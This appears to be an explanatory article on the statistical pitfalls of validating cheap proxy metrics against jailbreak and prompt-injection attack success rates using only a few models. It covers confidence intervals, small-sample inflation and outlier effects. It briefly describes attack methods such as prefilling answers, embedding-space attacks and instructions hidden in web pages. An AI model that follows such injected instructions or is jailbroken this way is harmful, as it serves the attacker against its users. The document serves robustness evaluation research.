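# Validating a benchmark metric by correlating it with attack success across a few models: statistical pitfalls and remedies

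## What it means to say that a metric tracks attack success

Developers train most public large language models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a crime. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around that training. In a related attack called prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read while working for someone else, such as a web page, and hopes the model follows them. Security researchers measure how well a model resists attacks by running many against it and calculating the share that succeed, called the attack success rate (ASR).

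Measuring ASR properly takes a lot of computing, so researchers look for proxy metrics. A proxy metric is a score that is easier to obtain than ASR and is meant to indicate vulnerability, a model's underlying tendency to fail under a stated class of attacks. Researchers usually justify a proxy with a cross-model correlation. They plot one point per model, with the proxy on one axis and ASR on the other, and report a coefficient near 1. People draw several different conclusions from that coefficient, and it supports some of them far better than others.

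### The usual study

These studies vary little in design. Researchers choose k models, mostly ones they can download or reach through a paid API, and compute the proxy score for each. They run a fixed set of attacks against every model, and a judge (a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model) labels each response a success or a failure, which gives each model an attack success rate (ASR). They then plot the k pairs of proxy score and ASR and report a correlation, usually with a p-value.

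*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt et al., 2025) compares three scores with attack success across 33 open models. It measures attack success using 300 harmful requests and six attack algorithms that together produce 727 candidate prompts for each request. A model's "ensemble" attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which at least one of these prompts worked. The three scores take little compute, and each is the success rate of a much simpler attack. Direct prompting sends the harmful request unchanged. Prefilling begins the model's answer with words of agreement. Embedding-space attacks change the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model without changing its wording.

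A metric that tracks attack success is useful because running the attacks themselves is slow. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) report that six attacks took 1,731 seconds per request on average on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor, while direct prompting took about one second. For 300 requests, that is roughly 144 hours per model instead of five minutes. Some strong attacks also need the model's weights, which companies that sell closed models don't release. Helm, Liu and Yang point out that new weights or a new system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer puts before each conversation) require a fresh evaluation, and they consider it impractical to evaluate every configuration fully.

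Helm and colleagues used an unusually large number of models, about 80. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used eight. *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (Ganiuly and Smaiyl, 2025) tested four models on five tasks and reported correlations of −0.89 and 0.77 among its own metrics.

### Attack success rate

ASR has a short formula with several decisions inside it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the common version. Take n harmful requests and allow up to K attempts at each. Let $y_{it}$ be the model's response on attempt t at request $q_i$, and let the judge J return 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Then

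$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for at least one } t \le K\,\big].$$

If 20 of 50 requests yield at least one success, ASR is 40%, whether the attacker needed one attempt or all K.

Other studies use different denominators. Maple and colleagues count violating responses as a share of all responses under attack. In the public contest behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the denominator was the number of chats with the model, and the most vulnerable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a success rate of 8.5%. That rate is not comparable with one that counts a success when at least one of 727 candidates works.

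The number of attempts alone can change ASR substantially. If each independent attempt at a request has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p = 1%, this chance reaches about 60% after 90 attempts. ASR also depends on the judge. In their tests, one attack scored 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a language-model judge.

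For these reasons, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats any reported ASR as an estimate of a probability of success. That probability is defined only once someone has specified what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest, and what the attacker may do. A proxy that "tracks ASR" is therefore correlated with one such estimate.

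### Correlation, p-value and confidence interval

Five invented models are enough to show how the statistics work.

| Model | Proxy score | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% |
| B | 20 | 30% |
| C | 30 | 25% |
| D | 40 | 60% |
| E | 50 | 65% |

Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_j-\bar{x})(y_j-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_j-\bar{x})^2 \; \sum (y_j-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

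The mean proxy score is 30 and the mean ASR is 40. The products of the deviations add up to 1,200, and the squared deviations add up to 1,000 for the proxy and 1,750 for ASR, so r = 1,200/√(1,000 × 1,750) ≈ 0.91. r always lies between −1 and 1, and it equals −1 or 1 only when every point lies on one sloping line. Doubling all the proxy scores, or adding 20 to each, does not change r.

Spearman's rho (ρ) is the same calculation on ranks. Without ties, it reduces to $\rho = 1 - 6\sum d^2/(k^3-k)$, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. In the table, only B and C are out of order, each by one place, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Rho equals 1 whenever both scores put the models in the same order, even if the relation between them is curved.

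The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if the proxy and ASR were unrelated. For rho, we can calculate it by counting rankings. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, of which five give a rho of 0.90 or more and another five give −0.90 or less, so p = 10/120 ≈ 0.08. The standard formula for Pearson's r, which assumes roughly bell-shaped data, gives about 0.03 for the same table. The usual threshold for significance is p < 0.05, so the correlation is significant by Pearson's r but not by rho.

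*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares an internal signal connected with refusal to attack success rate (ASR) across five persona traits given to a single model. Pearson's r was 0.954 (p = 0.012), and Spearman's rho was 1.000 (p = 0.017). Spearman's p-value is larger despite the perfect coefficient because five points can be ordered in 120 ways, which makes 2/120, or about 0.017, the smallest possible two-sided p-value. These points are traits within one model, whereas a cross-model correlation needs a model for each point. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports a correlation of ρ = −0.64 between parameter count and ASR across seven models, but with p = 0.12, this does not establish that bigger models are safer.

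A low p-value is evidence against "no relation at all", but it doesn't measure how strong the relation is. That requires a confidence interval. If the study were repeated many times with new models, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true correlation. The usual method converts r to z = artanh(r), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(k−3), and converts the two endpoints back to correlations. For the five models above, the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.99.

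### Five claims from one scatter plot

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, about outcomes somebody observed, from inferential claims that reach beyond those outcomes, and from evaluative claims such as "this system is safer". The distinction carries over to proxies, though it needs finer steps. Researchers use the same plot to support at least five conclusions:

1. Agreement: the proxy and ASR line up on the models in the study.
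2. Generalisation: they would line up on other models too.
3. Prediction: from the proxy score of a new model one can state its ASR to a useful accuracy.
4. Added value: the proxy improves on predictors that people already have, such as general capability.
5. Causation: changing what the proxy measures would change the model's vulnerability.

Pearson's r summarises the plotted points, so it bears directly on only one item in the list, agreement. Four models are enough for this purpose because the claim doesn't extend beyond them. The only other evidence a reader needs is the plot and an account of how each score was obtained.

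Generalising to other models requires researchers to say which models they mean, test a sample that resembles them, and include enough unrelated models to make the confidence interval narrow. The formulas for p-values and intervals treat the models as independent draws from some population, but in practice researchers test the models they can run. Maple and colleagues found that their three smaller systems lost more safety under attack than their five larger ones, but they called the finding tentative because they had tested so few systems.

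*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) studies language models that sort search results. It compares each model's attack success rate on general web-search data with its rate on specialised collections, from biomedicine to fact checking. The correlation was r = 0.969 with p = 0.0003, which together imply a sample of seven models. The paper concludes that vulnerability is mainly an "intrinsic model property". The correlation is very strong, but both rates were measured with the same two kinds of injected prompt. The data therefore fit a narrower conclusion equally well, that a model vulnerable to these two kinds of prompt on one set of documents is also vulnerable to them on another.

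### Why a high correlation is not accuracy

Readers most often overrate r when they judge how well a proxy predicts attack success. Across the five invented models, r = 0.91 and the best-fitting line is ASR = 4 + 1.2 × proxy. That line predicts an ASR of 40% for model C, but the actual figure is 25%. For a new model with a proxy score of 30, the 95% prediction interval runs from about 5% to about 75%.

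The typical distance of the points from the fitted line is about √(1−r²) times the standard deviation of ASR. That standard deviation is the typical error of guessing the average ASR for every model. A proxy with r = 0.5 removes 13% of that error, one with r = 0.87 removes half, and removing 86% requires r = 0.99. If ASR has a standard deviation of 30 points across models, predictions from a proxy with r = 0.87 are still off by about 15 points on the models used to fit the line, and usually by more on new models.

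Rank correlations have even less to do with accuracy. In the comparison across model families by Beyer and colleagues, direct prompting had the best rank agreement of the three proxies, with ρ = 0.94 and a Kendall's τ of 0.83. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders, so 0.83 means that, ties aside, the two scores agreed on the order of about 92% of pairs. But direct prompting mostly succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the full ensemble broke almost every time. Models with quite different ensemble ASRs therefore have direct-prompting success rates within a few points of each other, and a straight line fits badly. The linear correlation of 0.87 and the rank correlation of 0.94 in the paper's abstract belong to different proxies, and no single proxy achieved both.

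Ranking models also takes more data when their scores fall in a narrow band. If a model complies with 1% of unmodified harmful requests, a test of 50 requests will find no failures about 60% of the time, and the model will then tie with one that never complies. Beyer and colleagues saw this effect when they found that direct prompting ranked models better than the other proxies only with about 50 requests or more. A good ranking may be enough to pick the most robust of ten versions of a model, but it isn't enough to decide whether a model's ASR is below 10%.

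A correlation also does not measure whether one metric gives consistently higher values than the other. Helm and colleagues scored the same models with a keyword judge and with a language-model judge, and the two sets of ASRs correlated at r = 0.86 and ρ = 0.87. The keyword judge was still more permissive, so different models would pass a 10% limit on ASR depending on the judge. In the study of LLM rankers, r was 0.969 even though every model fell slightly below the line on which both ASRs are equal.

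Showing that a metric predicts ASR requires reporting its error, in percentage points of ASR, on models not used to fit the relation, alongside the error of a simple baseline. Helm and colleagues report both. Their method places each model on a map according to its answers to a few prompts, then predicts its ASR from nearby models whose ASRs are known. They split 79 models at random into 50 for fitting and 29 for testing, did so 200 times, and averaged the absolute error. The baselines were the mean ASR of the fitting models and the mean ASR of those from the same provider. With five prompts per model, a blend of the map-based prediction and the model's raw score on those prompts had a lower error than either baseline under both judges.

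### Added value and causation

The same-provider guess is a demanding baseline because a developer's name is easy to look up. A proxy can correlate strongly with ASR and predict new models tolerably, yet still be redundant because something simpler predicts ASR just as well. Comparing errors with and without the proxy shows whether it adds value. In the tests by Helm and colleagues, a standard statistical model of test-taking (the Rasch model, which gives each prompt a difficulty and each language model an ability) had a mean error of 12.5 points at five prompts. Adding the map and the raw score reduced it to 10.8. This gain is real but modest, and part of it may come from the raw score. The advantage also shrinks quickly as more prompts are used. The blend of map and raw score was better than the raw score alone by about five points at five prompts and by no more than 0.3 points at fifty.

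Most proxies need to predict attack success better than general capability does, since a more capable model may both score well on the proxy and resist attacks for reasons unrelated to what the proxy measures. How well capability predicts attack success varies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* compared ASR with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and judged that a model's family and training recipe mattered more than its raw capability. A plot of proxy against ASR leaves out capability, family and training recipe, so its r cannot show whether the proxy is a better predictor than they are.

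Showing causation requires an experiment that changes the quantity the proxy stands for in a given model and measures ASR before and after. The plot could look just as convincing if developers who train hard against jailbreaks also happened to produce models with good proxy scores. In that case, improving only the proxy score would leave a model as easy to attack as before.

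## What a correlation over four to ten models can show

A team that correlates a proxy with attack success rate (ASR) over five models would get a different r with another five. With so few models, the difference can be large enough to turn a strong correlation into a weak one or reverse its sign. This is the main obstacle to the claim of generalisation, that the proxy and ASR would also correlate on models outside the study. More than a century ago, statisticians worked out how much r varies from sample to sample, and their results apply to language models with few changes.

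### How much r varies between samples

William Gosset, writing as "Student" (1908), studied the problem in *Probable Error of a Correlation Coefficient* by drawing samples from real data. He started with records of the height and left middle finger length of 3,000 criminals, which had a correlation of 0.66 across the whole group. He divided the records into 750 samples of four people and calculated r for each.

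In *Frequency Distribution of the Values of the Correlation Coefficient in Samples*, the statistician Ronald Fisher later tabulated Student's results for samples of four. The correlation r was above 0.9 in about 24% of the samples and below about −0.1 in about 12%. Student found that r varied much less in larger samples, with a standard deviation of 0.47 in samples of four, 0.27 in samples of eight and 0.10 in samples of thirty.

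Suppose a proxy's true correlation with ASR is 0.66 and models vary as those people did. Even if every study measured the proxy correctly, about a quarter of four-model studies would report an r above 0.9, and about one in eight would report a correlation with the wrong sign.

### The Fisher interval

Let R be the true correlation, the one a team would find if it could test an unlimited supply of models of the same kind, and let k be the number of models it does test. In large samples the standard deviation of r is about

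$$\frac{1-R^2}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

This formula is awkward to use because the spread depends on R, which is unknown. The spread is also lopsided when R is high. If R is 0.9, for example, r can fall far below it but can rise only 0.1 above it. Fisher complained that near 1 the curve becomes "extremely distorted and cramped".

His remedy was to change the scale. If z is some function of r, a small difference in r becomes a difference in z that is larger by the slope of that function. A slope of 1/(1−r²) cancels the factor 1−R² in the formula above, so z has nearly the same spread whatever R is. The function with that slope is

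$$z = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = \mathrm{artanh}(r).$$

A more exact calculation replaces k with k−3, which gives z a standard error of 1/√(k−3). On the z scale, the step from r = 0.90 to r = 0.95 is as large as the step from 0 to 0.34.

For r = 0.90, z is 1.472. With five models the standard error is 1/√2 = 0.707, so the 95% interval for z is 1.472 ± 1.386. Converting the endpoints back to correlations gives 0.09 to 0.99. A correlation of 0.90 over five models is therefore compatible with almost no relation and with an almost perfect one. Ten models narrow the interval to 0.62 to 0.98, and twenty narrow it to 0.76 to 0.96. With four models it runs from −0.45 to nearly 1, and with three it can't be calculated because the standard error formula divides by zero.

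A small study can still be informative if its correlation is extremely high. The study of search-ranking models found an r of 0.969 across seven models, with an interval from 0.80 to just under 1, so chance is a poor explanation.

The Fisher interval assumes that the models are independent draws from the population of interest, which is doubtful when several come from the same developer. It also assumes that the two scores are roughly bivariate normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and their scatter plot forms an oval cloud.

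When its assumptions hold, the formula is accurate even with five models, although textbooks often warn against using it on very small samples and some recommend it only from ten observations up. Tarasińska (2008), in *On Two Confidence Intervals for the Correlation Coefficient*, tested it on samples of five observations. She generated 10,000 bivariate normal samples for each of five true correlations and calculated the 95% interval for each sample. The intervals contained the true value 95% to 96% of the time.

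The intervals in her simulation were nevertheless too wide to be much use. Correlations range from −1 to 1, so an interval can be at most 2 long. The average length was 0.8 when the true correlation was 0.9, 1.4 when it was 0.5, and 1.6 when it was zero.

The 95% interval assumes that the data are normally distributed, but ASR data often are not. An ASR cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and models tend to bunch near one end. When Beyer and colleagues sent harmful requests unmodified, most models complied less than 5% of the time. Such skew can make a 95% interval miss the true value much more often than 5% of the time. A researcher with five models has too few points to check whether the data are skewed.

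### What chance produces when there is no relation

Student also used the same criminals' measurements to create data with no underlying correlation. He paired the heights in each sample of four with the finger lengths in the next sample, so the two measurements came from different people. The resulting values of r spread almost evenly from −1 to 1, whereas in large samples they cluster around zero. When he divided the range into thirteen bands, the eleven inner bands each held between about 41 and 67 samples, compared with the 56 expected from an even spread.

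From this experiment and another with samples of eight, he guessed a general formula. When two normally distributed variables are unrelated, the relative frequency of each value of r is proportional to

$$(1-r^2)^{(k-4)/2}.$$

He could not prove the formula, but Fisher did so in 1915 and called it "absolutely correct".

With four models the exponent is zero, so if a proxy is unrelated to attack success, every value of r from −1 to 1 is equally likely. A four-model study would then find an r above 0.9 or below −0.9 10% of the time. The two-sided p-value is 1 minus the absolute value of r. Ganiuly and Smaiyl tested four models and reported correlations of −0.89 and 0.77 among their metrics. If each point in those correlations was one model, the p-values are 0.11 and 0.23.

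With five models the curve is a half-ellipse, highest at r = 0, and values beyond 0.9 in either direction occur about 4% of the time. High values quickly become rarer as k grows. The table shows the main quantities for four to ten models. Its last two columns give the smallest absolute correlation that reaches p < 0.05 in a two-sided test.

| Models | 95% interval when r = 0.90 | Chance that r is beyond ±0.9 with no relation | Pearson's r needed | Spearman's rho needed |
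|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.45 to 1.00 | 10% | 0.95 | cannot reach it |
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 | 4% | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.33 to 0.99 | 1.5% | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.2% | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.04% | 0.63 | 0.65 |

With five models, a correlation of r = 0.90 is statistically significant, but its confidence interval extends down to 0.09, so the result only makes a true correlation of zero somewhat implausible.

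### Testing ranks by counting

Unlike the threshold for Pearson's r, the exact test for rank correlation doesn't assume that the data follow a bell curve, because it only counts how many of the possible orderings give a correlation at least as strong, in either direction, as the observed one.

Four models can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. One ordering matches the proxy ranking and one reverses it, so even perfect agreement has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. No ordering of four models can therefore be significant at the 5% level. With five models, perfect agreement has a p-value of 0.017, but swapping one pair of neighbours raises it to 0.083.

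With six models, the two rankings can disagree slightly more and still give a p-value below 0.05. Of the 720 possible orderings, twelve either match the proxy ranking or differ from it by one or two separate swaps of neighbouring models. Another twelve are equally close to the reverse ranking. A study with two such swaps therefore has a rho of 0.89 and a two-sided p-value of 24/720, or 0.033. If instead one model moves past two others, rho is 0.83 and the p-value is 0.058.

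A researcher who predicted the direction of the relation before seeing the data can count only the orderings in that direction, which halves these p-values. Perfect agreement over four models then has a p-value of 1/24, or 0.042. Halving is legitimate only if the researcher would have counted an equally strong correlation in the other direction as a failure.

*On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) recommends using at least five systems when checking automatic scores for machine-written text against human judgement, on the grounds that five is the fewest that can give a significant Pearson correlation. Five is the correct minimum for a two-sided rank test. Pearson's r can reach significance with four models, or even with three if r is above 0.997, but only because its significance test assumes normally distributed data.

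The invented models A to E from the previous section show how much this assumption can matter. Their Pearson correlation was 0.91, and the standard formula gave a p-value of about 0.03. The counting method also works for Pearson's r. Of the 120 ways to assign the five ASRs to the five models, four give a correlation of at least 0.91 and four give a negative correlation at least as strong. The p-value is therefore 8/120, or 0.067, so the correlation is significant at the 0.05 level under the standard formula but not under the counting method.

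### Why significant correlations from small studies are too large

Small samples understate correlations on average. Fisher calculated that when the true correlation is 0.5, the average r over many samples of four is 0.44. But he called it "altogether fallacious" to adjust an observed r upwards on this basis. The average is too low partly because r cannot exceed 1, which leaves less room for error above a positive true value than below it. On a different scale, the average estimate is too high.

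Publishing only significant results exaggerates correlations. Suppose that a proxy has a true correlation of 0.5 with ASR, that many teams each test it on six models, and that only significant results get published. With six models, a positive correlation is significant only if it exceeds 0.81, so every published one would overstate the true value. According to the exact distribution that Fisher derived, about 17% of the teams would reach significance, and their positive correlations would average about 0.88. Predicting ASR from a proxy with r = 0.88 would remove about half the error of guessing the average ASR, while a proxy with r = 0.5 would remove only 13%. Readers of the published papers would therefore greatly overestimate the proxy's usefulness, even though none of the teams made a mistake.

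Testing more models reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it. With ten models and the same true correlation, about a third of studies would reach significance, and the positive correlations among those studies would average about 0.75.

Selecting for strong results inflates published correlations, whether a journal insists on p < 0.05 or a team drops a proxy because its first scatter plot looks weak, or moves the weak result to an appendix. The amount of inflation depends on how many weak results readers don't see, which they usually cannot know. If a team committed to reporting its correlation whatever the outcome, that correlation avoids this kind of inflation, but its confidence interval is just as wide.

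### What a non-significant result leaves open

By the same calculation, a non-significant result is weak evidence that a proxy is useless. With ten models and a true correlation of 0.5, about two studies in three would find no significant correlation. A team could test a moderately good proxy on ten models, obtain r = 0.45 and p = 0.19, and wrongly conclude that the proxy does not track ASR. Even an r of zero over ten models has a 95% interval from −0.63 to 0.63.

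Rank correlations need a slightly wider interval. For Spearman's rho, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) multiply the standard error in the formula by √(1+rho²/2) in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* reports a rho of −0.64 between parameter count and ASR, for which this formula gives an interval from −0.95 to 0.31. The interval includes strong negative correlations, so this non-significant result does not show that size makes no difference.

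Non-significant differences between two proxies need the same caution. Deutsch and colleagues studied automatic scores for machine-written summaries, which stand in for human ratings much as a proxy stands in for ASR. They wanted a pair of scores where they could be fairly sure which was better, so they took ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, and made a damaged version that used only a random share of the summary's words. They compared the two with Williams' test, a standard test of whether one score correlates better with human ratings than another. Over 16 summarisation systems, the test almost never detected the difference, however many words they removed. A report that the two scores were "not significantly different" would therefore have reflected the weakness of the test.

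### When the tested models are the only ones of interest

All of these calculations treat the tested models as a sample from a larger population, and a researcher might reasonably object that they are not. If a company can license only six models and tests all of them, the correlation across those six is the correlation for every model it could use. Nobody drew the six at random, and the company has no interest in other models, so it doesn't need an interval for a wider population. The objection has some force in AI security, where a few developers make most of the widely used models and one study can cover nearly all of them.

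Statisticians faced this objection in 1908. Student wrote partly in response to a study by R. H. Hooker, who had correlated weather and crops over 21 years, all the years of modern English farming for which he could get information. Student replied in a footnote that the larger population "need not actually exist". We can imagine farming continuing indefinitely under the same conditions and treat the 21 years as a sample of that. The larger population of language models is less imaginary, since developers keep releasing new models.

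Measurement noise affects the correlation even if the models are not treated as a sample from a larger population. Each ASR is estimated from a limited number of requests. If a model's true ASR, its rate over an unlimited supply of similar requests, is 40%, its measured ASR on 50 requests has a standard error of about 7 points. If the true ASRs of the six licensed models have a standard deviation of only 5 points, most of the variation in the measured ASRs is noise, and a proxy that matched the true ASRs perfectly would correlate with the measured ones at only about 0.6. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the same noise would lower the correlation only to about 0.96. Errors that affect both the proxy and ASR can instead raise the correlation.

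The company can measure this uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples the requests and keeps the six models fixed, rather than treating the models as a sample. Deutsch and colleagues describe this version of the bootstrap. The company draws 50 requests at random from its list of 50, allowing repeats, and recalculates both scores and the correlation for the six models. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the correlations as an interval. This interval is the right one for a claim about these six models and requests of this kind.

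The objection also does not apply to the exact rank test, which does not need a population of models. A proxy that ordered four fixed models at random would put them in exactly the right order one time in 24, because four models have 24 possible orderings.

However, the company had to measure the ASR of all six models to calculate the correlation, so it no longer needs a proxy for them. A proxy saves work only on models whose ASR nobody has measured, such as next month's release or a version of one of the six after further training. A paper that recommends using its proxy in place of attacks is therefore making a claim about models outside the study, and the number of models tested matters again.

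Deutsch and colleagues tested what happens when researchers ignore this, using three collections of summaries from 58, 16 and 25 systems. They repeatedly split the systems and source documents at random into halves, calculated a 95% interval for a score's correlation with human ratings in one half, and checked whether the interval contained the correlation in the other half. When they calculated the interval as if the systems were fixed, it did so only 58%, 70% and 68% of the time.

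The paper compares these figures with a target of 95%, which is too strict because the correlation in the other half has its own sampling error. A sound interval would contain that correlation only about 83% of the time. The fixed-system intervals fall well short of even 83%. When the researchers resampled both systems and documents, the figures rose to 82%, 98% and 94%. Much of the uncertainty therefore came from the choice of systems, and an analysis that holds the systems fixed omits that uncertainty.

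Resampling both systems and documents also gave wide intervals for ROUGE-2, a score that the field already relied on. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of consecutive words that a summary shares with a reference text. Over 16 systems, Kendall's τ, which measures rank agreement, had a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.84 between ROUGE-2 and human ratings. At the lower end, ROUGE-2 would put more than half of the pairs of systems in the wrong order. Over 58 systems in a different collection, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74.

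Most studies of jailbreak proxies use fewer than 16 models, and resampling cannot make up for the shortage. If a researcher resamples five models with repeats allowed, about 10% of the draws contain only one or two different models. Two different points always lie on a straight line, so r in those draws is 1, −1 or undefined. With four models, about a third of the draws contain only one or two different models.

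## High correlations produced by outliers or shared measurement

A single model that lies far from the rest can produce an r above 0.9 even if the other models show no steady relation. An error that affects both the proxy and ASR can do the same. A significance test does not detect either problem because it only addresses chance, and testing more models does not reduce a shared error.

### Outliers in machine-translation research

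Machine translation researchers have long used the same kind of plot to validate proxies. Human ratings of translations are slow and expensive, so developers rely on automatic metrics. The best known is BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. For an annual conference, organizers gather competing systems, have people rate their output, and correlate each metric with the ratings, using one point per system.

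Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) reanalysed the conference's 2019 data in *Tangled up in BLEU*. Raters had scored translations from 0 to 100, typically giving 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system. Metrics that use a reference translation generally correlated with these ratings at above 0.8. The researchers wanted to know how much this correlation depended on a few systems far worse than the others.

They avoided the mean and standard deviation because outliers distort both. Instead, they took the median human score, found each system's distance from it, and multiplied the median of those distances by 1.483 to get a typical distance. They then removed any system more than 2.5 typical distances from the median score. The rule used only human scores because a system with ordinary human ratings and an unusual metric score is an error by the metric, which a validation study has to include.

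The rule found outliers in 12 of the 18 language pairs. The table gives some of the correlations before and after removal. YiSi-1 and YiSi-2 both measure similarity of meaning, but YiSi-2 compares the translation with the original text and needs no reference.

| Language pair | Systems | Metric | r, all systems | r, outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22, then 20 | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
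| English–German | 22, then 20 | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English–German | 22, then 20 | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 11, then 9 | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Lithuanian–English | 11, then 10 | BLEU | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gujarati–English | 11, then 10 | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| English–Russian | 12, then 11 | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |

YiSi-2 on English–German is the most striking case. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.92 over 22 systems, which would easily pass a significance test, but its scores had no relation to human ratings among the 20 ordinary systems. The high correlation came almost entirely from YiSi-2 correctly giving one terrible system a low score.

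The outliers also hid differences between metrics. BLEU looked almost as good as YiSi-1 on English–German until the researchers removed two systems. *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) describes the same effect in grammatical error correction, where including one entry that human judges ranked last raised most metrics' correlations so much that they were hard to tell apart.

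Removing an outlier can also raise r. Most metrics gave the Gujarati–English outlier too high a score, so r rose without it. For this reason, Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) adds that an extreme point may be a genuine observation. A language model that fails under almost every attack is one example, and a proxy that identifies it has some use. But the evidence then supports only the claim that the proxy can spot a very weak model.

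### Leaving out one model at a time

Five or six models provide too few scores to estimate the typical distance from the median. A simpler check is to drop each model in turn and recalculate r.

Suppose four models have proxy scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40 and ASRs of 5%, 9%, 6% and 6%. Their correlation is zero. Adding a fifth model with a proxy score of 90 and an ASR of 80% raises r to 0.93, which is significant by the standard formula. Dropping any one of the first four leaves r between 0.93 and 0.98, while dropping the fifth returns it to zero. Spearman's rho, which uses ranks, reduces the fifth model's influence but doesn't remove it, and is 0.67 for all five.

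A paper can report all its leave-one-out correlations in one line, and a reader with the underlying table can calculate them in a few minutes. They show how much the result depends on each model, but they are not a new significance test, and each uses one fewer model than the original. The check is nearly useless for a four-model study because each correlation then uses only three points, which often lie close to a line by chance. Three unrelated, normally distributed pairs of scores give an r beyond ±0.9 about 29% of the time.

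### Four models in two pairs

The check also fails when the unusual models come in groups. The prompt-injection study by Ganiuly and Smaiyl is a good example because it reports scores for all four models. Its Resilience Degradation Index (RDI) measures how much an injected instruction reduces task performance. Its Safety Compliance Coefficient (SCC) is the share of safe responses, weighted by the model's confidence in them. Its Instructional Integrity Metric (IIM) measures how similar a model's outputs are with and without the injection.

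| Model | RDI | SCC | IIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.117 | 0.932 | 0.884 |
| GPT-4o | 0.143 | 0.915 | 0.862 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.231 | 0.824 | 0.781 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.279 | 0.792 | 0.756 |

The study reports correlations of −0.89 between RDI and SCC and 0.77 between SCC and IIM, but doesn't state what each data point is. The four model averages in the table give correlations of −0.997 and 0.999, so the published coefficients can't come from those averages. They may come from separate scores for each model on each task, which would give 20 points, but those points would still represent only four models.

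The four models behind the correlation of −0.997 form two tight pairs, with the two OpenAI models in one corner of the plot and the two open models in the opposite corner. Dropping any one model leaves the correlation between −0.995 and −0.999, but it also leaves a model in each corner. Without GPT-4, for example, GPT-4o is still there, so this check can't show whether the correlation depends on the gap between the pairs.

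Swapping the SCC scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and those of the two open models, reverses the relation within each pair, yet r is still −0.87. Most of the correlation comes from a single comparison between the pairs, in which the OpenAI models did better than the open ones on both measures.

The two pairs differ in many ways, including the temperature setting used in the test. Ganiuly and Smaiyl ran the OpenAI models at temperature 0, which makes output as repeatable as possible, and the open models at 0.2. RDI and SCC do also agree on the order within both pairs, though two unrelated scores would do that one time in four.

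Makin and Orban de Xivry demonstrate the general effect with simulated data. They generated 20 points with no correlation, split them into two groups of ten and moved the groups apart. The further apart the groups were, the higher r became. If two equal groups differ by d within-group standard deviations on both scores, and the scores are unrelated inside each group, the expected correlation is

$$r = \frac{d^2}{d^2+4}.$$

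Groups four standard deviations apart give a correlation of 0.8, and groups six apart give 0.9. To check for this effect, researchers can drop whole groups, such as all the models from one developer, and see whether the relation holds among the rest. In the four-model study, that leaves only two points, which are too few to test the relation.

### Very weak and very strong models

Outliers and separated groups both raise r by widening the range of the models. The same thing happens when the models are spread out evenly. Suppose a proxy predicts ASR with a typical error of e points, and its predictions have a standard deviation of s points across the models tested. Then

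$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

If a proxy's predictions have an error of 15 points, r is 0.55 when the predictions have a standard deviation of 10 points and 0.89 when the standard deviation is 30 points. A team can therefore raise its correlation without making the proxy more accurate by adding one model with no safety training and one with unusually heavy defences.

Comparing only systems of similar quality can have the opposite effect and lower the correlation. The organisers of the 2019 translation evaluation noticed that in 7 of 18 language pairs, correlations fell towards zero, or below it, as they restricted the comparison to the best systems. Mathur and colleagues tested whether this happened because metrics fail on good translations. They computed the correlation for each group of four systems adjacent in rank, from the worst to the best. On German–English, BLEU's correlation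 with the ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth. Across language pairs, they found no consistent trend with quality. They suggest that the systems in such a group are often so close that their order is mostly chance.

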